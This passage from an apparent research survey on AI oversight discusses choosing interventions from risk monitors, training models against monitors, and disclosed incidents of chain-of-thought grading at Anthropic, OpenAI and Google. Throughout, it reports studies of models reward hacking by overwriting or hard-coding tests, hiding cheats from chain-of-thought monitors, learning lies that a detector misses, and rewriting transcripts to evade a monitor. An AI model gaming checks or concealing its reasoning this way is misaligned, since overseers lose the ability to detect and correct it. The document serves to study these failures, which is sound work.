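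Apple tasting has local observability because allowing an action is one of the two competing choices and also reveals the outcome. An overseer who reliably sees the harm from allowed actions can therefore learn with little extra loss and no separate audit. But learning can be impossible even when most outcomes are visible. Bartók and colleagues give a problem with two actions and six outcomes in which the learner can identify four outcomes but cannot tell the other two apart. The better action can depend on how often each of those two occurs, so the learner may never find out which action it is. An overseer would be in this position if a harmless network request and a slow data leak looked the same in every log and audit.

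### The same risk, different interventions

Even an exact risk score may not be enough to choose an intervention. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares two situations in which an agent has the same 82% risk of failing. In one, an expert could still take over and finish the task. In the other, the task has become impossible, so the best action is to quit.

Suppose both situations are equally common, success is worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and a handoff subtracts 0.05. Continuing is worth 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64 on average. An overseer who can distinguish the situations hands over in the first, which is worth 0.95, and quits in the second, which is worth 0, for an average of 0.475. An overseer who sees only the score has to treat both alike. Always handing over is worth (0.95 − 1.05)/2 = −0.05, so the best rule is to always quit, which is worth 0. Even though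 the score is correct, this overseer averages 0.475 less per task than one who can distinguish the situations.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters in ALFWorld, a simulation in which agents carry out household tasks through text commands. They used two small language models as agents, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, without training them on these tasks. At selected points, a controller could let the agent continue, hand the task to an expert planner built into the simulation, or quit. The values were the same as in the example above, with an added penalty of 0.01 per step.

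Ordinary logs would have recorded only the result of the action taken. To get the missing outcomes, Zhang and colleagues replayed each task to the same point and tried the other actions from there. They trained monitors that differed only in what they learned to predict. Every monitor used the same type of statistical model and the same 26 features, such as the step number and the agent's stated confidence. For each monitor that produced a single score, the controller used two thresholds to choose among the three actions. The table gives the average shortfall from the best action at each point, which Zhang and colleagues also call regret. The main test had 26 runs, and a second test had 8 runs with most decisions in the middle of a task.

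| What the monitor learned to predict | Regret in main test | Regret in mid-task test |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail if it continues | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Value of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether a handoff would succeed | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Value of a handoff minus value of continuing | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Value of a handoff | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Both values, kept separate | 0.069 | 0.095 |

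In the main test, predicting the value of a handoff instead of predicting failure reduced regret by 0.419 (95% interval 0.340 to 0.501). Predicting the difference between the values of handing over and continuing did less well than predicting the value of a handoff alone, probably because the difference doesn't indicate when to stop. A handoff can be better than continuing and still be worse than stopping. In the mid-task test, handing over at every point, which needs no monitor, had a regret of 0.263, and the failure monitor did no better.

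Recalibration does not solve this problem. It adjusts a score so that, for example, agents with a score of 80% fail 80% of the time. The usual methods stretch or compress the scale but keep the cases in the same order, so every threshold on the new scale has an equivalent on the old one. Among cases with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was the best action in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds of case were mixed along the scale. Platt scaling, a standard recalibration method, reduced the calibration error of the agent's stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318. Isotonic regression, which can merge different scores into one, made the failure monitor's decisions worse.

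Zhang and colleagues also ran 300 new tasks in which GPT-5.4, instead of the planner, took over from the agent. The best controller in this test used the features directly and had learned from the outcomes of all three actions.

| Policy | Tasks completed | Tasks handed over | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 24% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand over | 40% | 100% | −0.391 |
| Failure monitor | 37% | 48% | −0.146 |
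| Quit after one step | 0% | 0% | −0.010 |
| Controller trained on all outcomes | 45% | 35% | 0.020 |

The best controller completed more tasks than the failure monitor and used fewer handoffs. However, its average value was only slightly higher than that of quitting every task after one step, and Zhang and colleagues cannot say how much of its advantage came from better handoffs and how much from better decisions to quit. Their comparison of training targets also used only the built-in planner, not a real handoff.

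The benefit was smaller elsewhere. In ScienceWorld, another interactive simulation, the controller reduced regret from 0.245 to 0.169. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer, regret fell from 0.423 to 0.394. On the question-answering test HotpotQA, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. All of these experiments concerned agents that failed at tasks, so they do not show how large the effect would be for cheating or sabotage.

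The best thing to predict also depended on the quality of the expert. When the planner made random moves up to 40% of the time, predicting the results of a handoff still worked better than predicting failure. When the planner took only two steps and then stopped, the failure monitor did better, with a regret of 0.232 against 0.316 for the monitor that predicted the value of a handoff. Only the monitor that predicted both values beat it, at 0.106. Each figure comes from only six runs, but they suggest that an engineer who changes the intervention may also have to change the monitor. With a human expert, timing could matter too. Gaube and colleagues note that the person must understand the situation before a handover is safe.

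### What engineers can still build first

Engineers can build the logging, the safe copy, the feature extraction and the risk estimate before anyone has chosen the interventions. It may even be better to keep the risk estimate separate from the decision. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four AI code reviewers for the probability that a proposed change to a program would fail its tests. One version of the prompt treated both kinds of error as equally bad, and the other treated accepting a bad change as ten times as bad as rejecting a good one. This difference should lower the threshold for rejection from 50% to about 9% without changing the estimated probability, but the reported probabilities moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, in no consistent direction. Some of this was ordinary variation between answers, and for one reviewer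 Kudum and colleagues could not rule out that all of it was.

They then applied the ten-to-one rule in ordinary code to the probabilities from both prompts. For all four reviewers, the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt led to lower losses. The largest reduction was from 3.53 to 1.08 per pair of one good and one bad change. Rejecting everything would have given a loss of 1, so the separated design avoided the harm from the mixed prompt but did not make the reviewers useful at the ten-to-one ratio.

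The overseer has to know roughly which actions the rule will block before planning the audit, and may then have to relax the rule to get enough data. Predicting what an intervention would achieve also requires an intervention to test. This need not double the work each time. In a separate ALFWorld experiment with four possible actions, Zhang and colleagues kept 92% of the improvement with a quarter of the extra runs. They also found that controllers trained on one of the small models worked almost as well on the other. As long as the model stays frozen and its tasks stay similar, engineers can reuse earlier runs and add new ones for each new intervention.

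## What happens when a model is trained against its monitor

Once engineers retrain a model with a monitor's score in the reward, they can no longer rely on the error rates they measured for the monitor before retraining. Training may reduce the bad behaviour, or it may only make that behaviour harder for the monitor to recognise.

### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Suppose the coding agent receives a reward for passing the tests and a penalty if the monitor flags it. Training then reinforces any attempt that avoids the penalty, whether it is honest or only looks honest to the monitor. If the agent becomes more honest, its state has changed as the overseer intended. If its cheats only become harder to recognise, the result is *monitor degradation*, a fall in what a monitor can detect caused by training or another intervention.

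Figures from Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, show how honesty and disguise compete. A small model, Qwen3-4B, solved coding problems and could cheat by overwriting the function that ran the tests. The reward was 3 for passing plus 0.5 for code that compiled, and the penalty for a flag was also 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the expected rewards are

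cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest work: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

because about 35% of honest attempts succeed and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of them. More generally, let s be the share of honest attempts that succeed and k the penalty as a multiple of the reward for passing. TPR is again the monitor's true positive rate, and FPR (1 − TNR) is its false positive rate. If a cheat always passes the tests, honest work has the higher expected reward when

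TPR − FPR > (1 − s)/k

In the example, the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 0.65. But if the model happens to find cheats that the monitor flags only half the time, the left side drops to 0.4. The expected reward for cheating is then 2.0, compared with 1.25 for honest work.

A larger penalty makes the condition easier to meet. With k = 0.5 the right side is 1.3, which even a perfect monitor cannot reach, and with k = 2 it is 0.325. But the penalty is the difference in reward between a flagged cheat and an unflagged one, so doubling it doubles the incentive to hide cheating. The experiments, which used ten runs per setting, were consistent with this. Light penalties did not reduce cheating, while stronger ones suppressed it but encouraged evasion.

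Easier problems raise s, which favours honesty without increasing the incentive to hide. When Wong and colleagues trained the model with no monitor, it learned to cheat in every run on the hard problems and in 60% of runs on an easier set.

### OpenAI's experiment of March 2025

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues described how OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger frontier reasoning model during training. For two widespread forms of cheating, the monitor flagged 95% of cases when it could read the chain of thought and 60% when it could read only the actions and outputs. Because the monitor caught so many cases, the next question was whether its verdicts could also be used to train the model not to cheat.

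The researchers tried this on a less advanced reasoning model, which had to fix code so that failing tests passed. The prompt told the model not to edit the tests, but nothing prevented it. An attempt counted as cheating if all the tests passed but at least one failed after the researchers undid the model's edits to the tests. One copy of the model only had to pass the tests. Another also had to avoid triggering a GPT-4o monitor that read only its chain of thought.

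The copy trained only on the tests cheated more and more often, but so openly that by halfway through training the monitor was flagging nearly every cheat. The copy trained against the monitor produced more genuine solutions and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor eventually flagged almost none of its cheats. Its written reasoning looked like ordinary work on the problem. An overseer who had only the monitor would have concluded that the cheating had stopped.

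Baker and colleagues also used the monitor to filter finished solutions. Each copy produced up to 32 solutions to a problem, and the researchers kept the first one that the monitor accepted. Early in training, the copy trained against the monitor produced more genuine solutions than the other copy, and no more accepted cheats. About a quarter of the way through, its rate of accepted cheats began to rise quickly, while the rate for the other copy, which cheated openly, stayed low. Midway through training, the monitor often rejected all 32 of the openly cheating copy's solutions. That is a drawback, but an overseer can see that a model has produced no acceptable answer, while an accepted cheat goes unnoticed.

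A developer who could measure cheating directly could stop training before the hidden cheats appeared and keep the early gains. The researchers could do this because they had built the tasks to make cheating measurable, but they doubted that such a measure would exist for more complex work. Their monitor was also easier to evade than most, since a monitor that read the model's actions could have noticed the edited tests.

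### Controlling for accuracy

A chain of thought may also become less informative because the model gets better at the task and has less to work out in writing. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) therefore controlled for accuracy when they compared training incentives in *Reasoning under Pressure*. Incentives that set the model against its monitor still reduced monitorability, as Zhou and Tao recount in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026). Rewarding the model when the monitor judged it correctly produced only limited and inconsistent gains. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that a right-or-wrong verdict may give the model too little guidance on how to change its reasoning.

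In an earlier paper from the same group, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 7 billion parameters on three tasks with known flaws. A similar model monitored their chains of thought. In the coding task, a program that passed two visible tests but failed a hidden one could still earn full reward. In the mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number. In the translation task, the model had to translate a mathematical statement into the formal language Lean, and the checker tested only whether the result compiled.

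| Task | Reward | Cheating | Genuine solutions | Monitor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Task only | 96% | 3% | 92% |
| Coding | Task and monitor | 72% | 25% | 28% |
| Coding | Task, monitor and information | 12% | 71% | 89% |
| Mathematics | Task only | 99% | 1% | 32% |
| Mathematics | Task and monitor | 97% | 1% | 6% |
| Mathematics | Task, monitor and information | 1% | 19% | 94% |
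| Translation | Task only | 85% | 14% | 16% |
| Translation | Task and monitor | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Translation | Task, monitor and information | 26% | 23% | 51% |

On the coding task, the model trained against the monitor cheated less for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 steps, then returned to cheating as the monitor stopped catching it. On the other two tasks, the monitor performed badly even when the reward depended only on the output, and adding its verdicts to the reward made its performance worse. The researchers had encouraged cheating on two of the tasks, with training examples for coding and hints in the prompt for mathematics, so the figures don't show how often models would find these cheats on their own.

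Accuracy is hard to compare across these rows because it depends on how common cheating is. When 72% of attempts are cheats, a monitor that labels every attempt honest is right 28% of the time, which is the accuracy in the table. Separate error rates are available for one coding model that the group later trained the same way and chose because it concealed its cheats well. It cheated in 86% of attempts. The monitor flagged 1.4% of those cheats and 2.9% of the other attempts, for a g-mean squared of only 0.014.

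The information term in the table rewards the model for writing reasoning from which its own output is easier to predict. The reason for using it is a limit on what any monitor can achieve. Let I be the mutual information between the chain of thought and whether the model cheats, given the prompt. If δ is the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading the chain of thought as well as the prompt, then

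0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2I)

If I is 0.02 nats, the gain is at most 20 percentage points, and if I is zero, there is no gain. Computing I during training requires knowing which attempts are cheats, so the reward uses the information about the whole output instead. This includes information unrelated to cheating, and it may be in a form that only the model can use. In one run on a separate arithmetic task, the chain of thought was highly informative by this measure, but the monitor could not follow it. The model also did badly at the task.

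Later training can undo some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* retrained the coding model that concealed its cheats, using a similar information reward that did not use a monitor. Averaged over five runs, cheating fell from 86% to 27% of attempts, and the share of cheats the monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37%. Missed cheats therefore fell from 85 to about 17 per 100 attempts. The monitor still missed most cheats, and it is not yet clear whether the gains would survive further training.

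### Why accuracy before training is a poor guide

Wong and colleagues separated the effect of a penalty from the effect of a monitor's weaknesses. They made artificial monitors by reversing some of the true labels at random. These errors follow no pattern, so a model can't learn to produce cheats that the monitor tends to miss. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. This suggests that the real monitors failed largely because their errors were predictable.

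The same study compared several language models as judges. They were about equally accurate on stored examples, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during training, and cheating remained in fewer of their runs. A developer who compared the judges only by their accuracy on stored examples would have had no reason to prefer the more capable ones.

In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in the reward fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, whose verdicts were not used in training, also fell, by 30% to 34%. The judges may have shared weaknesses, so their agreement would have been poor evidence that the model was honest.

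For monitors that read activations, the result also depends on how training uses the monitor's score. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) found that one monitor still detected known cheats after its score was used to shape the reward, but flagged none of them after training adjusted the model directly to lower that score.

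### Honesty or evasion with a lie detector

Training with a monitor can also produce the behaviour the developer wants. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports both outcomes and identifies three conditions that influenced which one occurred.

The researchers built a set of 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicted the facts. In one example, a finance chief asks a company's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the false answer denies an incident that is in the company's log. They trained a lie detector on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. A truthful answer scored 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. These scores represent reviewers who prefer the lie unless the detector flags it.

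If a model told lies without regard to the detector, the expected reward for a lie would be

2 × (1 − TPR) − TPR = 2 − 3 × TPR

This is less than 1 whenever the detector flags more than a third of lies, so a detector that flags 60% should make honesty clearly better. Yet models trained by reinforcement learning lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector flagged fewer than about 70% of lies. They had learned to tell the kinds of lies it missed. With a detector that flagged 95%, one such model lied in 8% of its answers.

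Whether a model learns to evade its monitor also depends on how much it can explore during training. Reinforcement learning lets a model try different answers and learn which lies go undetected. Cundy and Gleave compared this with direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from fixed pairs of answers and has little chance to discover what the detector misses. Models trained with direct preference optimisation lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic detection rates.

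The remaining condition was the strength of the penalty for moving away from a reference model, which was fairly honest in this case. When the detector flagged about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of answers were undetected lies. The penalty mattered much less when the detector flagged about 90% of lies.

A detector could still be useful after a model learns to evade it. After a model was trained against a detector that flagged 57% of lies, nearly all its answers scored below the alarm threshold, but many scored well above typical truthful answers. A lower threshold could have caught many of the lies, but with more false alarms.

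None of the three conditions removes the incentive to lie, because an undetected lie still earns the highest reward. The model therefore stays honest only if training doesn't find a lie that reliably escapes detection. The experiments used one dataset and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Larger models may make detectors more accurate, but they may also need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. Developers of reasoning models have been weakening the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

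### When a low score does not identify the state

A developer who trains a model against a monitor may take a low monitor score afterward as evidence that the training worked. Zhou and Tao tested this inference in October 2026 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they trained to write short programs. The reward depended on one visible test. Two hidden tests checked whether the solution was general, and a program that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one counted as reward hacking. The model usually hacked by writing the visible test's expected answer into the program.

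The researchers first checked four monitors on 256 stored attempts, half of them hacks. They measured each monitor's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen hack higher than a randomly chosen honest attempt. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A probe on the model's activations scored 0.775, and two monitors of early commitment scored 0.751 and 0.732. All three passed the check. A language-model judge scored 0.505, and the researchers left it out of the training experiment.

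The commitment monitors rely on this kind of hack needing no working out. They cut the chain of thought short, make the model answer immediately, and check whether the program matches the one it gave after reasoning in full. A match is suspicious because it means the model had probably settled on its answer early. One monitor makes five cuts, and the other makes only one, a quarter of the way through. Zhou and Tao trained the model three times against each of the three monitors, changing only the random seed.

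| Monitor in the reward | Score after training | Hacking rate in each run |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | Not applicable | 98% |
| Probe | Almost 0 in all three runs | 95%, 97%, 96% |
| Commitment, five cuts | Median of 0 in all three runs | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| Commitment, one cut | Median of 0 in all three runs | 93%, 13%, 9% |

All six runs against the commitment monitors ended with a median score of zero, but the model hacked in 88% to 94% of attempts in three runs and in 9% to 16% in the others. Suppose an overseer considers heavy and light hacking equally likely before seeing the score. If both always lead to a score of zero, as they did here, Bayes' rule gives

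P(heavy hacking, given a score of 0) = (0.5 × 1)/(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

The score therefore leaves the overseer's belief unchanged. The average scores did not help either. The monitor with five cuts averaged between 0.014 and 0.019 in all three runs. The monitor with one cut had its lowest average, 0.020, in the run with heavy hacking, and averaged 0.127 and 0.154 in the runs with light hacking.

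The monitors had been informative before training. In the run without a monitor, where nearly every attempt was a hack, the five-cut measurement gave a median of 1. But a model can commit late either because it is solving the problem or because it settles on the hack later, and in the runs with heavy hacking it settled on the hack later. The penalty also made a low score easy to reach, because it applied to any attempt that committed earlier than the average for the same problem and so always favoured later commitment. Zhou and Tao acknowledge that the zeros are partly a product of this design, but the design does not explain why runs with the same score had such different hacking rates.

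Another cause of the probe's low score was that the activations were read at a different point during training. In the stored attempts, the researchers had read them at the end of the program. The training software read them after an added question about whether the model had answered truthfully, where the score was almost zero from the first step. These runs were therefore close to having no monitor, and they are weak evidence of how a working probe would have performed. They do show that a low score can also result from an ordinary engineering mistake.

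The hidden tests, which were not used in the reward, did distinguish the runs with light hacking from those with heavy hacking. Among programs that passed the visible test, 70% to 79% also passed the hidden tests in the light-hacking runs, compared with at most 3.4% in the heavy-hacking runs.

Three runs per monitor are enough to show that the same low score can accompany either heavy or light hacking, but not to estimate how often each occurs or which monitor is better. Even if one monitor had led to heavy hacking in all three runs and the other in none, the p-value would have been 0.1. More training might also have led to heavy hacking in the runs where it was light, since in one of the other runs heavy hacking began only at step 96 of 120. All the runs used a very weak penalty for moving away from the original model, which made evasion more likely.

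## Accidental training on reasoning at AI developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all try to keep the chain of thought out of the reward. Baker and colleagues showed that a model penalised for what it writes there may keep cheating but stop mentioning it. In 2026, all three disclosed that a reward had accidentally depended on the chain of thought. These incidents are unplanned experiments on how much training pressure it takes to degrade a monitor. The evidence of an effect is weakest for Anthropic, which had the largest known share of affected training, and strongest for Google, which studied only a small run.

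### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed an error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task), the code that computed the reward could read the chain of thought. In some cases, this code included a preference model, which scores answers by how good people would find them. The error affected tasks that involved using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. Anthropic found this and other training errors while developing Mythos Preview, but this one had already affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

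Anthropic does not know whether the exposure significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. It thinks it plausible that the exposure affected the model's ability to keep secrets, and results on one test of that ability did change. That test, SHADE-Arena, gives a model a secret side task and measures how often the model completes it without being noticed. When the chain of thought was long, earlier models almost never succeeded, but Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. On a second test, which Anthropic believes is closer to its own internal use, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting.

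The increase on SHADE-Arena is weak evidence about the error's effect. Mythos Preview is much more capable than its predecessors, which could explain the increase by itself. Opus 4.6 also isn't a clean baseline, because it was trained with the same error. A set of notes on Anthropic's system card, *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, reports that in tests where a model continued to compromise a piece of research, its reasoning and its output diverged in 65% of cases for Mythos Preview, 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. All three models had the error, so its presence alone can't explain the difference.

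The error does allow one comparison within a single model. A commenter on Redwood Research's criticism of Anthropic, discussed below, wondered whether the model's control over its chain of thought differs between software engineering, which the error did not affect, and the three kinds of task that it did. A difference would suggest that the exposure mattered, but the lack of one would be harder to interpret, since a model that learns to leave things out of its reasoning during office work may do the same when it writes code.

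Anthropic's safety argument depends little on the chain of thought being complete. The company writes that monitoring a model's reasoning is not, in general, a reliable way to detect harmful intent. It claims only that if a topic does not appear legibly in the reasoning, the model is probably not working through it in many sequential steps. In one test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. This is evidence against a hidden code in the wording, but the test can't show whether the model left anything out of its written reasoning.

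In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety group Redwood Research objected mainly to how often Anthropic had accidentally trained on its models' chain of thought (CoT). An earlier, separate error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to training in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to prevent this. Redwood argued that if a company can't keep a signal out of training, it can't fully trust safety tests that depend on keeping it out. Redwood did not consider the incidents representative of Anthropic's safety work, because preserving the chain of thought was not among the company's top priorities. It also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward.

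### OpenAI

OpenAI then disclosed a similar mistake. In a May 2026 message quoted by its president, Brockman (2026), the company reported "a limited amount of accidental CoT grading which affected released models". The graders were language models that read transcripts of attempts and gave scores used in the reward. OpenAI found the problem when it scanned past training runs with a system it had built to detect such grading automatically.

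Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses a draft analysis that OpenAI shared with outside reviewers. The affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. To check for damage, OpenAI compared the grader's scores with and without access to the chain of thought and found no clear difference. It also tracked Guan and colleagues' monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

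Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that a substantial effect was unlikely, but pointed out that both tests could miss a small one. Graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed with each other about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. If changing the prompt slightly alters 3% of verdicts, which Redwood thinks is plausible, the comparison could not rule out that access to the reasoning altered 1%.

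A small effect on the grader could still matter if the same kind of statement always triggered it. Redwood imagines a model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the exposed attempts, and a grader that lowers the reward only in those attempts. Since 1.5% of attempts were exposed, this would affect 15 attempts per million (the review gives 150, which would correspond to a rate of 1%). The model could learn to stop mentioning those goals without otherwise changing its reasoning.

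An average score would hardly register this. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 cases of misbehaviour and 9,000 honest jobs, and the monitor's g-mean squared is again 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Suppose also that ten of the 1,000 cases involve power-seeking, and that the monitor catches nine of them because the model writes down its goal. If training removes all nine disclosures, the monitor catches 891 cases instead of 900, and the score becomes

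0.891 × 0.8 ≈ 0.713

The monitor can no longer detect power-seeking, but the score falls by only 0.007, which is less than its standard error of about 0.008 with this many cases. If the test set contained no tasks that prompt the model to mention power-seeking goals, the score would not change at all.

A monitor damaged in this way would still be useful for some purposes. Redwood Research expects that the model's reasoning would probably still show when the model was attempting something damaging, so an overseer who uses the monitor to block actions would lose little. A developer trying to find out whether the model has bad goals before deciding whether to release it would lose more, because the same training can hide those goals while leaving damaging attempts visible.

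OpenAI also ran experiments to find out how much grading of the chain of thought it takes to change what a model writes. Several amounts of training did not change the properties it examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples to grading than the training of any affected model OpenAI had released. Redwood Research found this compelling for the properties OpenAI had examined, but thought that rare statements about goals might respond to training at a very different speed.

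The reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern that the exposure had raised about deploying these models. The reviewer also estimated a roughly 3% chance that training had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or something similarly worrying. These are personal judgements that rely on some trust in OpenAI. The reviewer wrote that the published analysis would not be at all convincing to a reader who assumed that OpenAI would select its evidence to reassure people.

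### Google

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small, and no production model came out of it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from the safety report Google published with Gemini 4 Argon.

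During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An overseer who watched only the terms would have concluded that hacking was declining when it was probably increasing.

The silent share is a share of hacks, not of all tasks, so its effect on a monitor depends on how many hacks there were. Suppose the number of hacks grew by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions. For every 100 hacks at the beginning there would then be 126 at the end:

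| | Beginning | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Silent hacks | 11 | 46 |
| Most that a monitor relying on mentions could catch | 89% | 64% |

On this assumption, silent hacks quadrupled while openly mentioned hacks fell by only about 10%. Most of the 61% drop would then come from fewer hacking terms per mention, which could also make the remaining mentions harder to notice.

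Google, unlike Anthropic, could compare the affected run with a similar one done after engineers had removed the reward's access to the reasoning. In that later run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. If mentions had dropped only because the model needed fewer words as it improved, they should have dropped in both runs. The reward's access to the reasoning is therefore the most likely cause of the drop, though two runs can't show how much the effect would vary if Google repeated them.

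### How much pressure is too much

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What judged the reasoning | Reward code, including some preference models | Language-model graders | A penalty for shortcuts |
| Known extent | About 8% of episodes for Mythos Preview | 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking | One small run |
| Comparison | Earlier models with the same error | Repeated training, for GPT-5.4 Instant only | A similar run without the exposure |
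| Finding | Effect unknown | No clear fall in monitorability | Silent share of hacks rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

It would be a mistake to conclude from these figures that exposing 1.5% of attempts is safe. A share says nothing about the absolute amount of training, and leading models go through a great deal of it. Redwood Research guesses that the whole reinforcement learning run for GPT-5.4 Thinking might have involved ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words). If the grader scored 1.5% of them and the reasoning changed its verdict in 1% of those cases, the affected part would be

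10¹³ × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 × 10⁹

or 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood considers it plausible that this exceeds the total training in almost any published study of how quickly monitorability declines. OpenAI knows the true figure but treats the scale of its training as commercially sensitive.

The pressure on a model's reasoning also depends on how much that reasoning affects the reward. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, so a model that openly planned one was likely to lose reward. OpenAI's graders could read the reasoning but seem to have mostly ignored it. Redwood Research roughly estimates that if the reasoning shifts the reward by only one ten-thousandth of the reward's total standard deviation, training on N attempts should change the reasoning about as much as training on N/10,000 attempts in which the reasoning accounts for all the variation in reward. A hundred million attempts of the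 first kind would then have about the same effect as 10,000 of the second. The estimate assumes small learning rates and simple training algorithms. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against it, but suspects that researchers at the leading companies know much more.

The timing of an error may also matter. The earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected very few samples, but Redwood Research thinks it could still have influenced the model's behaviour because it came near the end of training, when little training remained to undo the change.

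The pressure also depends on how detailed the feedback is, not just on the number of attempts and the size of the reward, because a model can learn more from detailed feedback. Anthropic tested this on a key component of the monitoring it uses during training by having Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of reward hacks to make the monitor less likely to notice them. With one attempt, the model reduced detection rates by 1% to 60%, but every hack was still detected often enough to count as a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the model got about 40% of the hacks below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically adversarial because Anthropic does not train against this monitor. Editing a transcript also differs from changing a model's parameters, but the test suggests that a grader that explains its verdicts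 could do more damage than one that returns only a number.

A model can also learn to leave things out of its reasoning from earlier models' transcripts, even if graders never saw its reasoning during its own reinforcement learning. Counting exposed episodes in one model's training would miss this effect. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned to imitate transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had learned from older ones. Anthropic traces this chain back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. For some of these transcripts, Anthropic also used filters that could read the chain of thought. Redwood Research has the same concern about OpenAI's models, which sometimes learn from their predecessors' outputs, and thinks this could affect monitorability more than the accidental grading did.

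Any threshold would therefore have to specify what the model might stop disclosing, how often it discloses it now, and how strongly the reward discourages disclosure. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, takes a step towards measuring how strongly the reward does so. It introduces a formal framework for quantifying which training pressures make a trait more or less common. A developer could use such a measure to compare two exposures of different sizes, which the share of episodes does not allow.

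### Finding the exposure itself

Developers can check whether a reward depends on the chain of thought much more easily than they can measure the damage afterwards. Redwood Research estimates that someone who inspected 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught Anthropic's larger error, provided that the person knew what to look for. If a share p of the inputs contains the chain of thought, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100 is

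1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

An inspector who checks 100 random samples has a more than 99.9% chance of finding at least one affected sample if the error affects 8% of them, as in Mythos Preview, and a 78% chance if it affects 1.5%, as in GPT-5.4 Thinking. For the earlier error in Opus 4.6, which affected 0.01%, the chance is only 1%, and the inspector would need to check about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance.

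A program can handle samples of that size. Redwood Research suggests altering only the chain of thought in random transcripts and checking whether the reward changes by more than its usual random variation. It estimates that noticing the error in the earlier Claude models would have taken one person a few hours, and that a process that fairly reliably caught faulty tasks before training would have taken a couple of weeks of work. The main difficulty is that a developer may not have a representative sample of tasks before training the first model on them. Checking the finished model's transcripts would be too late for that model but could still protect the next one.

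## How rewarding outputs alone can hide reasoning

Even if a developer's checks succeed and no reward ever depends on the chain of thought, rewarding outputs can still change the reasoning, and a model can also learn to misbehave without needing to write about it. The developer therefore can't be sure that a monitor that reads the reasoning will keep working. Google's comparison gives some reason to expect that it will, since in the measurements that Cheng quotes, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant once the reward no longer depended on the reasoning.

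### How a reward on the answer reaches the reasoning

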